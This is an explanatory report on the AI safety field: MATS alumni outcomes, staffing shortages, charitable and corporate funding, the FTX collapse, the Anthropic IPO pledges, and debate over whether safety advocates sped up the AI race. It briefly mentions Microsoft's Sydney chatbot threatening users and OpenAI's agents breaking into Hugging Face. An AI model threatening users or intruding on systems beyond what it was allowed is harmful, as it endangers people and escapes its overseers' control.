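In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research. By the autumn round, MATS had 527 alumni and claimed the 80% figure only for those who had graduated before 2025. The narrower claim is fairer, since many recent graduates have not had time to settle into a job.

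Figures like these depend on which alumni reply. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so about 157 people were eligible. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) said they were working on alignment. The true share among all 157 could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share was probably somewhat below 78%. The share in paid employment is less certain, because the 78% combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment with 29% who were doing independent research, which could be funded or unpaid. For the 49% alone, the same calculation gives a range from 22% to 76%. MATS said at the time that it was also tracing each graduate's job, mostly from public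 information. If the later claim of 80% is based on that work, it is much more reliable than the survey figure.

MATS's placement record would not describe the rest of the training system. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that MATS probably places its graduates better than most other programmes do because it is prestigious, and that short or remote programmes may lose more of theirs.

Even a perfect record of graduates' jobs would not show how much difference a programme made, because people who can win such competitive places might have entered the field anyway. Most of the existing evidence comes from alumni's own judgements. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure does not separate the two answers. Only 8% of those who had advanced in a job application thought MATS had contributed nothing.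 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". However, 30% of respondents would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many were already committed to the work. One respondent credited MATS with their move into technical research but was unsure whether the move was a good thing.

A better test would compare the last applicants accepted with the first ones rejected, who should be much alike, and see where both groups were a few years later. MATS is well placed to do this because its mentors rank applicants and it keeps a waiting list. The list had about 63 names in the summer of 2026, according to the unsigned MATS selection analyses (2026). Kidd has suggested a long-term comparison of several programmes' results. That would be useful too, but the programmes select different people, so differences in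 their results could come from selection as easily as from training.

Without such a test, cost-effectiveness models have to assume how many participants would have entered the field anyway. The Center for AI Safety published several models of field-building programmes in 2023, expressing the benefit in quality-adjusted research years. A simpler calculation shows how much the results depend on this assumption. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to $27,000 per fellow, or $2.7 million for 100 fellows, excluding housing and staff. Suppose that 80 of the 100 end up in the field. If 60 would have got there anyway, MATS has added 20 people at $135,000 each. If 75 would have got there anyway, it has added 5 people at $540,000 each. The cost per added person differs fourfold between these assumptions, and both fit the published evidence.

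### Better recruits, or more employable ones?

In late 2025 Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had obviously been getting worse for several rounds. He claimed that half the participants could not really explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that recent participants might be better machine-learning researchers than earlier ones, but considered them worse contributors to the field.

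Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to better mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. He thought Habryka had noticed a shift from theoretical to experimental research, with the average fellow now spending more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. Kidd welcomed this change.

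Habryka was unimpressed by most of these measures. Work at AI companies is now among the best-paid and most prestigious in the world, and a programme that leads to it will attract people who want those jobs and learn to pass its tests. His explanation therefore predicts a falling acceptance rate. Mentors' ratings would also rise if MATS had simply recruited more mentors who were looking for machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted this description of the mentors and called it "a feature, not a bug". He added that MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but fellows showed little interest. Another participant in the discussion suspected that fellows lacked the time because they have to compete for extension funding.

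A MATS mentor who joined the exchange took a position between them. The mentor did not think concern about extinction was a key qualification for a technical researcher, and cared more about a wish to understand deeply how intelligence works. But a large majority of the projects presented at the end of a recent round had seemed shallow to the mentor. Mentors might prefer fellows to spend three months thinking, but the fellows' careers benefit most from something they can show an employer.

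The MATS selection analyses give some support to each side. Mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four rounds before the summer of 2026, showing neither the rise Kidd described nor the fall Habryka saw. However, Kidd may have meant earlier rounds, and the mentors also changed. CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This is partly to be expected, since screening out low scorers narrows the range of scores among those admitted. Even so, rising CodeSignal scores are poor evidence of rising quality.

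Mentors also tended to rate a fellow high or low on everything at once, so their ratings could hardly reveal the trade-off Habryka alleges, in which stronger technical skills come with a weaker grasp of the danger. According to the analysis of a 2025 alumni survey with 123 replies, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills and 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. The analysis includes a warning that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

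The underlying disagreement between Habryka and Kidd is about what the field needs. MATS seems to select the right people if the field mostly needs those who can carry out experiments quickly and well. If it needs more people who can decide which experiments matter, Habryka has the stronger case, because Kidd agrees that most mentors no longer select for that ability. Kidd also thinks demand for strategic judgement may rise again as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

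### The jobs that stay empty

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that research fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese had counted in the whole field a year earlier. The review gives the fullest account of shortages available for 2026, but its author had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on information from MATS.

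Graduates of these programmes need supervision, but there are too few senior researchers to provide it. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage makes organisations extremely selective, because they can take only juniors who work well on their own. Recent progress in AI has shifted demand further towards experienced people. The shortage may prolong itself, because junior researchers take longer to become senior when nobody has time to supervise them.

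Research managers could relieve some of the pressure. They keep projects on course and develop the people working on them, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, some people who now plan to do research would achieve more by managing researchers. The paper also reports strong demand for information security skills. AI companies sought them in nearly half of their jobs on one specialised board, but very few programmes teach them with AI safety in mind.

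Operations staff, who manage contracts, money, recruitment and programmes, are among the hardest people to find. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want someone who already knows it to run a fellowship or recruit researchers. The shortage is worst for heads of operations and chiefs of staff, and one such vacancy can keep an organisation from hiring several researchers. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but few meet the employer's expectations. Candidates for senior posts tend to be short of either experience or commitment to the cause.

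The field is partly responsible for this. By one count in 2025, it had more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people who did not want to do research. Fellowships are also how newcomers learn the field and prove their commitment, so an experienced manager without research skills has trouble doing either. A technical manager with long hiring experience defended choosing a researcher over an outside manager with an MBA, arguing that he could teach a researcher to manage but could not teach a manager enough to judge research priorities. His argument is reasonable for research teams but much less convincing for finance, events or recruitment.

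The review also drew objections to its claim that almost no outside pool of field-builders exists. A reader pointed out that environmental, labour, religious and civil-rights movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group more than 130 years old, has about 4 million members. The reader suspected that the field either looks in the wrong places or is content with the people it already has. Organisers from those movements would have a lot to learn about AI, but unlike most 23-year-old researchers, they already know how to build local groups and keep volunteers.

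Policy organisations recruit under different constraints. Much of their work takes place in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. About 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for this work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that employers most want people who combine technical knowledge with an understanding of policy, and experienced political operators, but it relies on unpublished data and calls policy the area where it is least certain. The fullest public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023.

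AI companies compete for the same people. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a former White House adviser on AI joining OpenAI. Median pay for American professors in philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Access to unreleased models and decision-makers may attract them even more than money does. Each such move leaves the field with one fewer independent critic. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wants more such critics, and in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls for investigative journalists, expert commentators, advocates and company employees willing to object in public.

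The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker than the frequent complaints suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of one, and no published complaints from incubators, the programmes that help people start organisations. The paper's guess is that the number of AI safety organisations founded each year is in the low tens, and that perhaps only a few of them have much effect. There are still reasons to expect a shortage. In most institutions people compete to be in charge, but leading an AI safety organisation is riskier than doing research and often no better rewarded. Incubators and funders also look for credibility, which people mostly gain as researchers. MATS has begun to respond to the complaints by including a Founding and Field-Building track in its autumn 2026 round. Grantmakers are also scarce, so a new founder may wait a long time for a funding decision.

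### Rejected applicants

These programmes turn away many more people than they train. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the first form for MATS's summer 2026 round took each applicant an hour or two, that form alone took between 2,200 and 4,400 hours in total, or roughly one to two and a half years of full-time work. About 95% of those applicants received no offer. Many people apply to several programmes a year. Some in the field call rejected applicants "bycatch", the fishing industry's word for animals caught by accident.

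Programmes cannot choose very precisely among so many applicants. In the MATS selection analyses, all the information on the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. Applicants near the cut-off are therefore often accepted or rejected by luck. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. Despite the number of applicants, several fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for.

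The effect on individuals can be severe. One applicant, who describes the experience in an essay on the training system, finished a selective pre-university programme expecting the next step to be fairly easy, then spent six months applying for fellowships without success. Even a former MATS fellow reported in the 2024 survey that they had applied for years to every suitable AI safety job and had begun to doubt that their joining the field would help it. Applicants outside America and Europe have fewer programmes to try. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half its fellows are international, but a reader of the 2026 review complained that the few programmes open to the whole world are for technical people. The number of rejected applicants who give up on AI safety altogether is unknown.

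Programmes could reduce some of this waste with little effort, for example by passing strong candidates on to one another or explaining their decisions. In 2026 another applicant collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all of the letters included advice to apply again, whatever the reason for the rejection, and nearly half included a recommendation of BlueDot, which many recipients would already have known. A few contained no advice. ML4Good, which runs training camps, did better, with seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. It directs people who applied for the wrong track to the right one and invites overqualified applicants to teach.

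## Who pays for the field

Outside the AI companies, most of the money for AI safety comes from charitable donors, and most of the charitable money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving. In 2017 the whole field spent about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

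### The totals

The most detailed public list of charitable funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small online grantmaking platform, keeps up to date. The bulletin's figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Published grants from two funds; for 2026, its own forecast |
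| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | An estimate, since the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly other people's money, given on its advice; the 2026 target is no longer on its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | For 2026, an upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | $100M | Its own target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | For 2026, the main round only |
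| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Partly estimates |

The 2026 total is much less certain than the 2025 one because it relies on targets and forecasts. Some money is also counted twice when one funder gives through another, though Manifund thinks this makes little difference.

Coefficient uses a narrower definition in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Grantees often spend these commitments over several years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research covers two. Spending in 2026 will therefore be well below the sums announced.

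Governments spend less, with $10 million a year going to the American centre and an estimated $60–80 million to its British counterpart. Total public spending is higher because research councils and other agencies also contribute. Some of the public work also has private funding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million.

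AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety, but a crude estimate is possible. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is about $370 million before computing power, close to what Coefficient committed in 2025. Companies' support for outside researchers is easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 projects. The fund now appears to be winding down. Nvidia has since promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

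All this funding is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment. For every $100 of that, the charities on Manifund's list gave about 14 cents to AI safety. The comparison is rough, but the gap would still be very large after correcting for its two main problems: the $400 billion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and the 14 cents excludes the companies' own safety teams.

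### Depending on one funder

Coefficient's share of the charitable total was about 72% in 2025 and should fall to about 54% in 2026. The field depends more on Moskovitz than the 54% suggests, because he also funded $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round this year. Before 2026, SFF distributed only money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Grantees' announcements can obscure this dependence. The research organisation FAR.AI reported a year of broad support in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), but a single grant from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, was for $28.7 million, according to a copy of the grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026).

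A dominant funder influences which projects people propose. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. Increasingly, its staff identify a gap, sketch an organisation that would fill it, and recruit a founder. This can produce useful organisations that nobody had thought of starting, but a founder whose idea does not interest Coefficient has few other places to seek funding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient's position keeps it from funding whole groups of projects. The Long-Term Future Fund used to support many individuals and unusual projects with $5–6 million a year, but its recorded grants fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

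People may also hesitate to criticise a funder they need. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of research on existential risk in 2021. Cremer reported that senior scholars had privately worried that people would lose grants from Open Philanthropy and similar sources because of such criticism. It is hard to tell how common this fear is, since people who keep quiet leave no evidence. Some critics do speak up. In 2026, readers of a recruitment post by Coefficient openly attacked the funder's hiring and its past grant to OpenAI. But people can lose a grant over public statements. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund the alignment researcher John Wentworth because it found some of his statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

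The funder can also change its mind. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Lightcone Infrastructure lost its largest funder in the same period and turned to public donations. Moskovitz said his attention and political influence were scarcer than his money. He was entitled to decide this, but the affected groups could not have changed the outcome by writing a better application.

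### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the field lost a major funder within days. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

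Some grantees never received money they had planned around. Others had been paid and might have to return the money, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to "claw back" certain earlier payments. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of several leading effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million.

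A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been effective altruism's best-known donor, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes the damage to the movement's reputation. AI safety's reputation suffered too, because many of its organisations shared donors, staff and offices with the movement. For years afterwards, critics could cite FTX against any wealthy safety donor.

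Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for support, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how selective it would have to be. Tallinn and smaller donors also helped. *Longtermist Funders*, an unsigned overview from EA Crux Project, concludes that other funders have only partly filled the gap. For AI safety that now looks out of date, since Coefficient committed more in August 2026 than the Future Fund did in its whole existence. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. However, the recovery in AI safety funding left the field relying mostly on one.

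### Paid fellows in Washington

AI safety funding drew a different kind of criticism when it paid for people to work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were advising on AI in several of the offices shaping new rules.

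Critics said that a billionaire was buying attention for speculative dangers and drawing it away from present harms. They also argued that some proposed rules, such as licences for the most capable models, would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had links to two of these companies, through its early grant to OpenAI and through Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support and that its funders did not choose or place them. Fellows take instructions from the offices where they work. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress under a similar arrangement since the 1970s. That December, Politico reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for a group of AAAS fellows working on AI.

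Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that the funder dictated any rule. A funder hardly needs to give instructions, though, if the programme it supports mostly attracts people who already share its concerns. Conservative foundations relied on much the same effect when they paid for networks of young lawyers. Horizon's reply answers the charge of direct control better than it answers the concern about whom the programme attracts. The AAAS example shows that outside funding of fellows is normal, though it also suggests that Congress depends too much on interested parties for technical advice.

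### Too few people to give the money away

In 2026 Coefficient's main limit was staff time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He warned that with one fewer hire, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

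A commenter who had evaluated grants for SFF was puzzled by this and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators give away millions after a month or two of work. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it does harm, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations want money from other funders, others could use more but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some were still waiting for review. He said most of his new staff's time would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

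His reply suggests that the shortage is mainly of people who can create new projects. That does not fully answer the commenter, because the organisations still waiting for review only need somebody to read their case. Coefficient has since sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The average published grant from its main AI fund rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026, not counting a record $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. Making larger grants with fewer checks saves time, but one person's mistake can waste more money.

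People disagree about whether the grantmakers are qualified. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had successfully hired people straight out of university, and a reader responded that the ones he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Others complain that grantmakers in AI policy have rarely done advocacy themselves. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* answered that advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked, so they learn less from experience than one might expect. That may be true, but grantmakers are even further from the results, so it gives little reason for confidence in them.

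### Money from AI company shares

Much more money may be on the way. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, at $83 a share. It raised a record $81.3 billion, and the price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, examined its charitable promises:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
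- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion. Anthropic matches these one-for-one or three-for-one, depending on length of service, which could add roughly $53 billion.
- The seven founders have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic's prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that autumn. The combined value of the fund, the staff pledges and the company's match also changes daily. It was about $156 billion the day after pricing and $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion drop was more than six times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

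Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's first gifts in a new $50 million programme for the San Francisco area went to recipients such as a food bank and a homeless shelter. Charities for the global poor and for animals are also hoping for donations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to planned giving. If AI safety received a twentieth of that, its charitable funding would double.

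Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, but the sale did not commit them to donating any of the money. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, is more important for the field. It could become the second-largest funder of AI safety this year, although it has no application process for such work. An OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on AI risks. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels for the new money. At the time, OpenAI was also planning to list its shares.

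This creates a conflict of interest, because the field's work includes testing and criticising the companies whose shares would fund it. Coefficient funds Redwood, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. If so, a damaging finding about a company could reduce the funding for later investigations.

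The sharpest accusation concerns METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In September the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR's reviews of Anthropic were suspiciously favourable because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help support METR's funders. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. METR takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Moskovitz answered that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit", and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient had not received them. These answers address personal enrichment but not the institutional conflict, because a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give more when Anthropic does well. Comparing METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of rival companies would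 be a better test of bias than tracing its funding.

Funders can reduce the conflict. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Anthropic shares had already gone to a separate non-profit. Astralis is stricter and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Its target of $100 million for 2026 is a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give.

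## Whether the safety movement sped up the race it warned about

The most serious charge against the people who built AI safety is that they helped start the race they feared. On this view, they convinced ambitious people that advanced AI would be enormously powerful, then supplied AI companies with early money, staff and techniques. Documents support most of these claims, but how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result is a matter of inference.

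### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They had no product, and Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard", as quoted in Tremendous' *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026). One investor was Peter Thiel, who was also funding the annual AI conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel through that conference.

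According to Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and spent a year preparing to meet him. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which count as equal in value. Thiel agreed to see DeepMind's founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect Thiel with DeepMind and with inspiring one of its founders.

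Jaan Tallinn, later one of the field's main donors, also invested. He has pointed out that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The meeting and the investment are well documented. The claim that DeepMind would have failed without them is a guess, though not an absurd one, because so few investors were interested. Google bought the company in 2014.

### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

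Fear of Google was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) opens its history of the race with Elon Musk's birthday party that July, which Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, attended. Musk has said that he and Page fell out over whether AI endangered humanity. Earlier that year Musk had paid for the research grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference. In a May email that later emerged in litigation, Sam Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly build AI anyway and that it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. Altman had also discussed DeepMind's progress with Thiel, according to Hagey.

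An email from one of OpenAI's founders directly links worry about AI to the creation of a new competitor. The founders surely had other motives too, including ambition, and the email doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The field's largest funder joined in two years later. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains a grant of $30 million over three years, far larger than its other grants for AI risk. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

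Open Philanthropy's stated reason was influence. It expected that if transformative AI was developed within 20 years, OpenAI would matter far more than any group working only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a leading company with a safety programme would make the subject respectable and give safety researchers better careers. It described such bets as large investments in "a relatively small chance of very large impact".

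The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These close personal ties make it harder to regard the grant as a detached judgement, though they don't show that the reasoning was insincere.

An essay from that time, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI was drawing attention and money away from groups such as MIRI and FHI by presenting short-term work on capabilities as a route to safe superintelligence. Its author also thought that most of the work at OpenAI and DeepMind was probably irrelevant to superintelligence. The objection to presenting capabilities work as safety work has held up better than that guess, which now looks wrong.

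The grant money probably made little difference to how fast OpenAI moved, since its backers had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015 and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The endorsement may have mattered more, because it gave talented people who worried about AI reason to think OpenAI was a good place to work. A board seat gave much less influence than it had seemed to in 2017. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

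### The founding of Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Some of the founders had already done as much as anyone to speed up the development of language models. They had measured how predictably these models improve with size, data and computing power, and had led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 model that prompted many other companies to build large language models.

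The movement's donors paid for much of Anthropic's start. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the first investors, and FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn has said it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He denies that AI would have come much more slowly without his money, but concedes that an investor should also consider what happens if everyone who reasons as he does invests too.

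Anthropic's defenders argue that a company has to be a serious competitor before others will copy its safety practices. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed to beat its rivals on several tests, a participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* defended the claim as advertising. The participant wrote that being slightly better on selected measures a year after GPT-4 was "hardly a major accelerant". Another replied that perceptions matter a great deal. The defence was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer fits Anthropic now that it is one of the world's most valuable companies.

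The safety mission has become a commercial advantage. A commentary quoted in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, a page on the writer Molly White's website, attributes OpenAI's loss of its lead partly to the many people who left for Anthropic. It argues that Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build something godlike while seeing themselves as people who care about the dangers.

In 2024 Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist, to start a third company of this kind, Safe Superintelligence. Musk and Altman did not trust Google with advanced AI, Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI, and both times the distrust produced another competitor.

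### The dispute over human feedback

The charge about techniques concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a system's outputs and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the system until the reward model scores its outputs highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, at first on simple tasks and later on language models. Colleagues turned it into a product after he returned to theoretical research, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

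Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published soon after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the harder problems that would come next. He argued that somebody had to make the simple method work before anyone could study where it failed. He added that the same components are needed for more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't check alone.

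He also thought the harm was small. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Companies could have made a similar chatbot by having a model imitate good conversations, and they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable.

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He argued that the method was hardly inevitable, because other companies had not copied it in the years since GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

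The two then worked through the numbers and resolved much of their disagreement. Habryka was counting AI investment broadly, at $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total. Christiano accepted an increase of that size and calculated that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole release of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most AI investment and that the release had pushed Google and Microsoft into a race.

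They also looked for evidence on whether RLHF was necessary. OpenAI had two similar models from 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that favoured the reward-model version only modestly, but the two may also have differed in their data. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began to threaten users. Habryka treated Sydney as an example of a product without RLHF, relying on another writer's guess about its training. A reply argued that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

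On commercial value, Habryka seems to have been closer to the truth. A chatbot that behaves well on average can still be unsellable if hostile users can easily make it misbehave, and tests on ordinary tasks would not reveal this. Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is plausible, but if he is right, he deserves less credit for it as well as less blame. When another critic pointed this out, he answered that "doing things sooner" is most of what any research achieves, but that applies to a company's progress as much as to safety research.

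Christiano conceded two points that matter more than the dispute. The follow-up research he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected, so he could have waited. He also thought the better argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all.

### What would have happened anyway

The safety movement had no part in much of what made the race possible. Chipmakers were improving graphics chips for video games, academics made the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano adds that Alec Radford's idea of pre-training transformers on large amounts of text, which OpenAI developed, was also unrelated to alignment.

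The movement's contribution is easier to see in the decision to build very large models early and show them to the public. Google had the people, the chips and the transformer, but it moved more cautiously. PaLM, the Google model that was clearly larger than GPT-3, appeared in April 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3. Without OpenAI's example Google might have taken longer still, although it already had a capable chatbot in its laboratories by 2021. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that without OpenAI these developments would have come a year or two later. That is much longer than the weeks at issue in the dispute over ChatGPT, because it also counts the effects of GPT-3 and of OpenAI's existence. How much of this speed-up was due to the safety movement depends on whether Musk and Altman would have started an AI company without it.

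An earlier start may have some benefits. Christiano argued that if progress slowed, computing power and money would still accumulate, and AI would later improve more abruptly. He also expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous kind. One reader answered that people could use the extra time to agree not to rush, and that advanced systems help reckless developers as well as careful ones. Christiano's argument depends on researchers making good use of the dangerous period, which is hard to guarantee when several companies are competing.

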